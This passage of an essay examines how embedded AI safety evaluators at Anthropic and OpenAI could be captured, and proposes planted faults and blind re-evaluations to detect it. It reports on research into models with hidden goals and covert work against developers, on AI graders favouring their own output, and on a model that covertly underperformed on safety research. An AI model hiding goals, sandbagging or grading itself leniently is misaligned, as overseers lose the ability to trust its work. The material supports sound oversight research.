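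Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI each later agreed different terms with different evaluators.

### The autumn agreements

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. The company encouraged employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with a colleague. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes this as the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute.

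OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against the people using them, Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it works.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, agreed categories |
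| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | A narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and model behaviour | Details still under negotiation in October | Anthropic reserves approval over reports by new evaluators |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
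| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, within agreed access | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved models, documents and researchers | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without a public definition | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

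OpenAI can also request delays in publication. A delay gives it time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it, but could also keep a finding from the public until after a launch. An agreed limit on delays would make that harder.

The OpenAI agreements are short. Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has about six weeks, with a longer study planned for early 2027. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower. METR can still set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second, wider study of monitoring.

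Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator looking for sponsor capture would want to check that first. Anthropic's agreement with METR does cover the company's practices.

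METR takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free access to models. It relies on donors and public bodies, and METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. The $400,000 in credits at OpenAI is less than 1% of that, so losing free credits would not endanger METR's budget. Losing access to a leading developer would be much more damaging, because METR can't buy that access anywhere else.

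Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. Accenture is large enough to withstand a dispute with Anthropic, but the managers responsible for the partnership would be natural sponsors of a favorable report by Faculty.

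Of the outside evaluators at OpenAI, Goodfire has the most complicated relationship with the company. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still awkward to evaluate a possible future buyer. Mowshowitz thought the work looked like contracting for OpenAI. Contracting may well make OpenAI's models safer, but if that is what Goodfire is doing, its findings are closer to an internal team's than to an independent evaluator's.

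### Who may talk to the evaluators

Employees can tell an evaluator that a test is missing from the files, which the evaluator could not learn from the files alone. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's employees use, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Von Arx as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

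OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more people. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule guards against publishing gossip as fact. But if a tester tells Apollo that a manager shortened a test, and Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it, the manager may guess who talked. An evaluator could protect the tester by requesting the records of every test in that period.

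Employees had a recent reason to be careful. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, had worked closely on the METR report about Hugging Face. OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Two of the three linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

In all these accounts, the issue was sharing information with outsiders, but they differ on whether the sharing was improper. The researchers may have broken a reasonable confidentiality rule, or OpenAI may have enforced a rule more strictly because the disclosures were unwelcome. To tell which, an investigator would need to know what the researchers shared, what they were allowed to share, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases that did not embarrass it.

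Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an engineer who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with evaluators will probably say less to the next evaluator. All three researchers criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access during the week of the dismissal, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's commitment.

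### METR's judgement of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available evidence of how METR treats a company it works with closely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. It supports this with eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

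In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July, describing this as METR's best guess. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so their main reason for agreeing will weaken if the models become more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

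The reviewers read an internal version of the report that contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons to withhold the examples, since describing a gap in monitoring could help an attacker, but the omission made the company look safer. Readers learned of this only because an outsider saw both versions and could say that the missing examples were unfavorable.

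METR based this review solely on the internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight. It had agreed to the review before Anthropic announced expanded access in October, and did not use that access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. After the company commented, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but kept its conclusions. An unused veto can still influence what reviewers write, but here it did not prevent a damaging sentence about the report's adequacy.

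A second review, published on 5 November, dealt with the danger that AI could automate AI research and drew on much more non-public information. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered.

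METR has also shown how to make a company's influence on a review visible. In May, after reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report, each with an appendix describing the differences. Readers could therefore see whether the company had improved its argument or the reviewers had softened their criticism.

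In both autumn reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's headline conclusion but disputed the reasoning or a threshold. Honest reviewers would do this if the company really posed little risk, but cautious reviewers might also do it to keep their access, because criticizing a company's methods harms it less than finding that its models are too dangerous to use. METR has not yet published a finding of the latter kind about a company where its staff work on site.

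### Proposals for stronger arrangements

Charnock and colleagues list seven choices a company and its evaluators must make: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to visit, what terms to accept, how much to publish, and whom to alert when something is seriously wrong. They recommend starting with the monitoring of internal AI agents, the restrictions on those agents, and model alignment.

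Under one proposal, outside evaluators would work continuously inside an AI company, with as much access as employees who do similar work. The company would explain any refusal to provide information. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly and keep editorial control, though the company would have a narrow right to redact. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. The company would also publish a plan for acting on the recommendations.

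Some of the protections proposed for companies could undermine the evaluators' independence. An exit clause would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. The developer could then wait to see whether the findings were bad before deciding, which would amount to a veto. The company could also supervise the evaluators' activity. This would help protect secrets, but a tester is unlikely to complain about a manager while a company escort is listening.

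They discuss cooling-off periods mainly for evaluators who might take secrets to a competitor. A rule against capture would look more like a US law they cite, which bars certain senior bank examiners for a year from taking paid work at a bank they supervised.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the leading developers. Under his proposals, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

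If the law required companies to host evaluators, a company would have less power to punish them by ending their access. The waiting period would also give evaluators time to finish their work. But the effect would depend on whether the law let a company choose its own evaluators. Amodei runs one of the companies the law would cover, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Rules that favoured large developers could still make evaluators more independent of those developers.

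### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing resident examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a public authority that can order the bank to change. The bank can't choose them, end their visit or keep them from its records. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and can't order it to do anything.

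There are also very few outside evaluators. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, and that large banks are audited by whole teams with decades of established procedure. Six people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and may spend most of their time keeping up.

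Bank examiners' legal powers have not reliably protected them from capture. In 2009, after the financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, mostly inside the New York Fed, one of whom said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." The interviewees described supervisors who deferred to the banks they oversaw, feared contradicting their superiors and softened their findings to reach a consensus.

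Part of the problem was that examiners had a legal right to a bank's records but needed its staff to explain them and point out what mattered, which gave examiners a reason to stay on good terms with the staff. Embedded evaluators at an AI company need the same help and have no legal right to the company's records. Beim's evidence comes from interviews about an institution that had just failed, when people had reason to look for someone to blame, and it can't show how often deference changed a finding. But the people interviewed were insiders describing their own workplace, and the New York Fed had asked for their criticism.

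The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. Segarra concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. She said her superiors pressed her to change that conclusion and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed rejected the allegation and said it based such decisions on performance. Goldman said it had a comprehensive approach to conflicts.

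Segarra sued in 2013. A judge dismissed the case the next year, mainly because the guidance she relied on was not a law or regulation covered by the whistleblower statute, and an appeals court upheld the decision. The courts therefore did not decide who was right about Goldman's policy or why she was fired.

Segarra had also secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one discussion, just after Fed staff had questioned Goldman about a deal that a senior supervisor considered legal but shady, one of them worried about discouraging Goldman from disclosing such deals in future. Wijk and colleagues had a similar worry about AI developers when they edited their report on OpenAI. The recordings cover a small part of the supervisors' work, and Segarra chose what to record, but they show that even examiners with legal powers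 may be lenient with a bank so that it keeps sharing information.

The study of examiners who took turns examining American banks found no sign that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs there. Embedded evaluators might likewise favour a company for reasons that a ban on taking jobs there would not address, such as sympathy for colleagues trying to make its models safer.

METR's staff can publish their conclusions about Anthropic, so other experts can compare them with later incidents and other evaluators' findings. Bank examiners lack this check because their reports are normally secret, and an examiner who was too gentle with Goldman could expect the report to stay that way.

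## Testing whether a team has lost its independence

Suppose the fictional company's evaluation team reports only four serious faults in a year. The products may be good, the tests may be weak, or the team may be favouring its sponsor. The team's final reports can look the same in all three cases.

| Explanation | Faults in the models | Faults the team noticed | Faults it reported |
|---|---|---|---|
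| Good products | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Weak tests | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Findings suppressed or played down | 20 | 16 | 4 |

The board sees only the last column. Planted faults and repeat evaluations help estimate how many faults the team misses, and drafts and logs record what the team noticed but left out.

A captured team may also test weakly, but it should miss more faults when it tests for the sponsor it favours, so the company has to compare results across sponsors too. If the team favours all its sponsors equally, this comparison won't reveal the favouritism, and the company will need an outside benchmark.

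### A sudden improvement in American audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, inspects a selection of the largest accounting firms' audits every year. It faults an audit if the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, which doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. It faulted 26% of the Big Four firms' inspected audits in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of the 2025 drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000.

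The firms may have become better at auditing. They had already improved in 2024, and Bill Flook of Checkpoint News reports that preliminary findings had pointed to further improvement. But the inspector had also changed. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff.

Accounting firms see their inspection reports in draft and can ask the PCAOB's board to remove findings. One year, four reports all had the same date, but the next year's dates were spread over almost nine weeks. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that some firms may have challenged their drafts, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

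In 2025 the PCAOB faulted about a third of the audits it inspected at each of the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. It also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The inspectors had therefore not become lenient with everyone. They may have been lenient only with the most powerful firms, or those firms may have improved more than the others. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, cautions that results may not be comparable between firms or years, because inspectors look at selected audits and risks.

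The drafts would help settle the matter. The law keeps the inspection process secret from the public, but accounting firms may show the drafts to their clients' audit committees, and CLS Blue Sky Blog urges the committees to ask for them.

### Planting known faults

Internal auditors at an AI company could plant faults in the models, code or logs that the evaluation team is about to examine, and keep a sealed list of the faults. For each sponsor, they would then calculate the share of planted faults that the team reported. They should also include some clean material, because a team that flagged everything would find every planted fault.

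In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had much less access to the model, failed. The exercise tested the teams' skill, but the same method could test for favouritism if a company repeated it for several sponsors.

Forensic laboratories have more experience with planted material. Accredited laboratories have to take proficiency tests, but their analysts usually know they are being tested, which *Blind testing in firearms* warns may inflate their accuracy. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, some laboratories analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although they would normally analyse a real sample once, and there are anecdotes of laboratories halting other work to concentrate on a test.

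The Houston Forensic Science Center avoids this by disguising tests as real cases. It first studied how evidence normally reached each section, so that the planted samples would look routine (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). Its firearms examiners reached no wrong conclusions in 51 disguised cases, but they answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer (*Blind testing in firearms*).

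"Inconclusive" can be the right answer when the evidence is poor. But an AI evaluation team could also give that answer to avoid ever being wrong, so auditors should count inconclusive answers separately for each sponsor.

A sponsor who learns which faults are on the list can leak it to a friendly team, or press for faults that nobody could find in order to discredit a strict one. Testers can also game the check if planted faults look artificial, since they can safely report a fault they know won't delay a real launch. The list should also include borderline faults, because even a captured team will probably report the obvious ones.

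### Eighteen faults for one sponsor and eleven for another

Suppose the auditors plant 20 faults in material for the head of product and another 20 in material for the head of research. The team reports 18 of the first set (90%) and 11 of the second (55%).

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. If the team's 11 misses had fallen at random among the 40 faults, they would have split at least as unevenly as two and nine about 3% of the time, so the two-sided *p* is about 0.03.

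The test accounts only for luck, so its result doesn't mean there is a 97% chance that the head of research has captured the team. The gap could have other innocent causes, such as a difference in how hard the faults were. Suppose any honest team would find 95% of easy faults and 40% of hard ones. It would find about 18 of the 20 faults in the head of product's set if 18 were easy and two were hard, but about 11 of the 20 in the head of research's set if five were easy and 15 were hard.

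A lack of expertise could have the same effect, for example if the head of research's material included chip-design software that nobody on the team understood. So could a lack of time, if the team had three weeks for one job and four days for the other, although it would be suspicious if the sponsor had deliberately handed over the model late.

Some invented probabilities show how much these other explanations matter. Suppose 10% of teams are captured, and 60% of captured teams would show a gap this large. If only 3% of honest teams would show one, a team with such a gap has a 69% chance of being captured. If differences in difficulty, expertise and time raise that share of honest teams to 20%, the chance falls to 25%. That is still well above the initial 10%, and high enough to justify an inquiry.

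The investigators could begin by testing another team on the same 20 faults from the head of research's set, with the same deadline and without the sponsor's name. If that team also finds about 11, the faults were probably hard. If it finds 18, the investigators should look at the first team's logs. A tester who never ran the relevant test may have lacked time or skill, but one who saw the fault and left it out has to explain why.

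The company should also decide in advance which sponsors to compare. Three sponsors make three possible pairs, and checking all of them makes it more likely that a large gap will appear by chance. A common correction divides the usual 0.05 threshold by three, so a *p* of 0.03 would not count as significant.

Small samples can also hide a real bias. If the team's true detection rate were 90% for one sponsor and 75% for another, the auditors would need to plant roughly 110 faults per sponsor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that plants 20 and finds no significant gap can conclude only that the gap is probably not enormous.

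### Repeating an evaluation blind

In a blind duplicate evaluation, a second team tests an exact copy of the model without knowing the first team's results or, if possible, who the sponsor is. The company needs both teams' complete lists of faults, with severity ratings. The Gujarat back-checks were similar, though they repeated individual measurements.

Comparing two teams' lists also gives an estimate of how many faults exist, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with six on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are about 20 in total, and the first team missed about eight. A low number of findings suggests a good product only if the estimated total is also low.

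The estimate assumes that one team's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the other team found it. Teams that use the same tools will find and miss the same faults. If all 10 faults the second team found were on the first team's list, the estimate would be 12, no matter how many faults both teams had missed.

A more direct sign of capture is that the first team is usually the milder one when the two teams disagree. Suppose they rate 14 shared faults differently, and the first team is milder on 12. A split at least that lopsided, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. But the second team may just be harsh, so the company should check whether the first team is equally mild for its other sponsors.

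A sponsor can undermine a repeat evaluation by telling the second team what the first concluded, or by giving it less computing power. The teams could also quietly agree to support each other, particularly if each will check the other's work next time. Randomly choosing which evaluations to repeat, after the first team has filed its results, makes both kinds of interference harder.

In summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety evaluations on each other's public models. Each company knew it was testing a rival, so the exercise was not blind, and no launch depended on the results because the models were already available. The exercise still showed that two competitors could exchange evaluations and publish what they found.

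### Comparing severity ratings and drafts

A company can compare severity ratings across sponsors using reports it already has, but the raw averages can mislead. If the team rates faults in the head of research's area as milder than those in the head of product's, they may really be milder. To check, auditors could remove the sponsors' names, ask outsiders to rate the same faults, and calculate how far the team's ratings differ from the outsiders' for each sponsor.

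Suppose that, on a five-point severity scale, the team rates the head of research's faults 0.8 points milder than the outsiders do, but the head of product's only 0.1 points milder. To check whether chance could explain the 0.7-point difference, a computer can shuffle the sponsors' names among the faults thousands of times and count how often the difference is at least that large.

The team could defeat this check by describing faults mildly, which would lead the outsiders to underrate them, or by splitting one serious fault into several minor ones. The outsiders therefore need the underlying evidence, such as a recording of the break-in, and should decide for themselves what counts as a single fault.

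If the company keeps every draft and records who asked for each change, auditors can see whether anyone softened a finding after the testers wrote it down. For each sponsor, they can count how many findings became milder, became more severe or disappeared, then compare sponsors using Fisher's exact test. Editing often makes drafts more cautious for good reasons, so a difference between sponsors in the share of softened findings is more informative than a high share alone.

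The Washington Post compared the draft and final versions of 12 audits by the inspector general of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. More than 400 negative references in the drafts were missing from the final versions, according to POGO. One draft questioned the legality of paying Egypt's government $4.6 million to free 16 American aid workers. Government Executive's *USAID Watchdog Softened Audits, Whistleblowers Tell Post* (2014) reports that that audit shrank from 21 pages to nine and lost its critical findings.

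The inspector general's office said it had confidence in the integrity of its work. Some of the 400 references may have lacked good evidence, and the total doesn't show how many favourable statements the editors also cut. But eight auditors and employees told the Post about the softening anonymously because they feared retribution, which makes ordinary editing a less likely explanation.

Some of the findings had moved into confidential letters to senior USAID officials. A sponsor at an AI company could similarly ask for bad news in a private message, or settle the wording in a meeting before anyone writes a draft. Auditors should therefore compare the final report with the test logs as well as the first draft.

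### Tracing incidents back to earlier findings

When a model causes harm or does something dangerous, the company can look up what its evaluators had concluded about that version. It needs incident records, the test logs and the original report. Each incident then falls into one of four groups:

- the team never tested for the problem;
- it tested but didn't find the problem;
- it found the problem and rated it as minor;
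- it gave a clear warning and an executive overruled it.

The third group is the most useful for detecting capture. For each sponsor, the company can divide the number of incidents in that group by the number of incidents in which the team had found the problem. It should use this ratio rather than a raw count because a popular product will have more incidents than a research tool.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described failures in a model that the company was trying out internally. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, so it paused access to the model and built new tests based on them. The original tests appear to have been incomplete, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that evaluators had played down a warning. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models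 from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after its recent incident disclosures.

A sponsor can distort the calculation by defining "incident" narrowly or keeping too few logs. Hindsight can distort it in the other direction, since a vague remark in an old report looks like an obvious warning once the accident has happened. To limit this hindsight bias, the company could mix in reports on models that caused no trouble, hide the outcomes, and ask reviewers which reports should have raised an alarm. Incidents are rare and happen late, so this method can confirm a pattern but will seldom reveal one in time.

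### When the company's own AI models help to evaluate

AI developers increasingly use their own models to write tests, run them and grade the results. Anthropic disclosed in early 2026 that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested Claude Opus 4.6. A model doesn't receive bonuses or promotions, but it may grade its own work too favorably, and a company can run thousands of copies with the same bias.

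In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether answers met specific criteria. A program could check some of the criteria, such as whether a text contained commas. When an answer had failed one of these, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. In a set of medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of models from different companies reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

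Other researchers think much of this apparent favouritism is confusion, because a model that can't answer a question will also struggle to recognise a wrong answer to it, whatever the source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier studies, replacing each judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. Confusion accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference, although a significant bias remained in around half of the tests. Many of the models were several years old, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) found that stronger models showed more harmful self-preference in the cases they got wrong.

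A model's ratings can also depend on whether the work appears to be its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions. A model judged the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own work than when a user presented it. In one test, this made the model five times as likely to approve code that had followed a malicious instruction. In another, the model normally rated a working example of code above a broken one 99% of the time, but this fell to 89% when it rated its code in the same reply that produced it.

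Simply telling the model that it had written the code had little effect in these tests. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, in which ten newer models rated sets of ingredients for a story. The label "your own selection" raised scores by about 0.4 points out of seven compared with "another language model", even when it was false. With no label, the models didn't favour their own choices after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that placed at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Judging stories depends more on taste than judging code does, which may explain the difference.

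A company could therefore test its AI graders in the wrong way and conclude that they are unbiased. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which graders were told that Claude had written a transcript. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured such transcripts by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 showed a larger bias. These results suggest that labels have little effect on the first two models, but Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when a model judged something it had just done. A better test would plant faults in the grader's own recent work and compare the score it gives in the same conversation with the score it gives in a fresh one.

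Using a rival's model as a second grader helps less than it seems to. Two graders that each miss 20% of faults will both miss 4% of faults if their errors are independent, but 20% if they always miss the same ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different kinds of AI judge made correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Agreement between AI graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

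Disagreement between AI graders isn't proof of bias either. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models often gave contrasting safety judgements of the same material. Anthropic used OpenAI's GPT-5 to regrade a sample from a test of political bias, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* attributed some differences to the weight each model gave to parts of the instructions. People who don't know which model wrote each answer should regrade a random sample, including cases on which all the AI graders agreed.

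An AI model can also do evaluation work badly for reasons unrelated to its own output. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI had no evidence that the model did this strategically, and the weaker work was associated with ethical doubts in the model's written reasoning.

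A model may leave planted faults unreported even though no manager has threatened or rewarded anyone. From outside, this could look identical to sponsor capture of human staff. A company might fix the first problem by retraining the model and the second by changing who the testers report to, but neither remedy would fix the other problem. The evaluation records should therefore show which judgements came from people and which from a model. They should also show who chose the model and wrote its instructions, because a sponsor could capture the evaluation by picking a lenient AI grader, without pressuring any tester.
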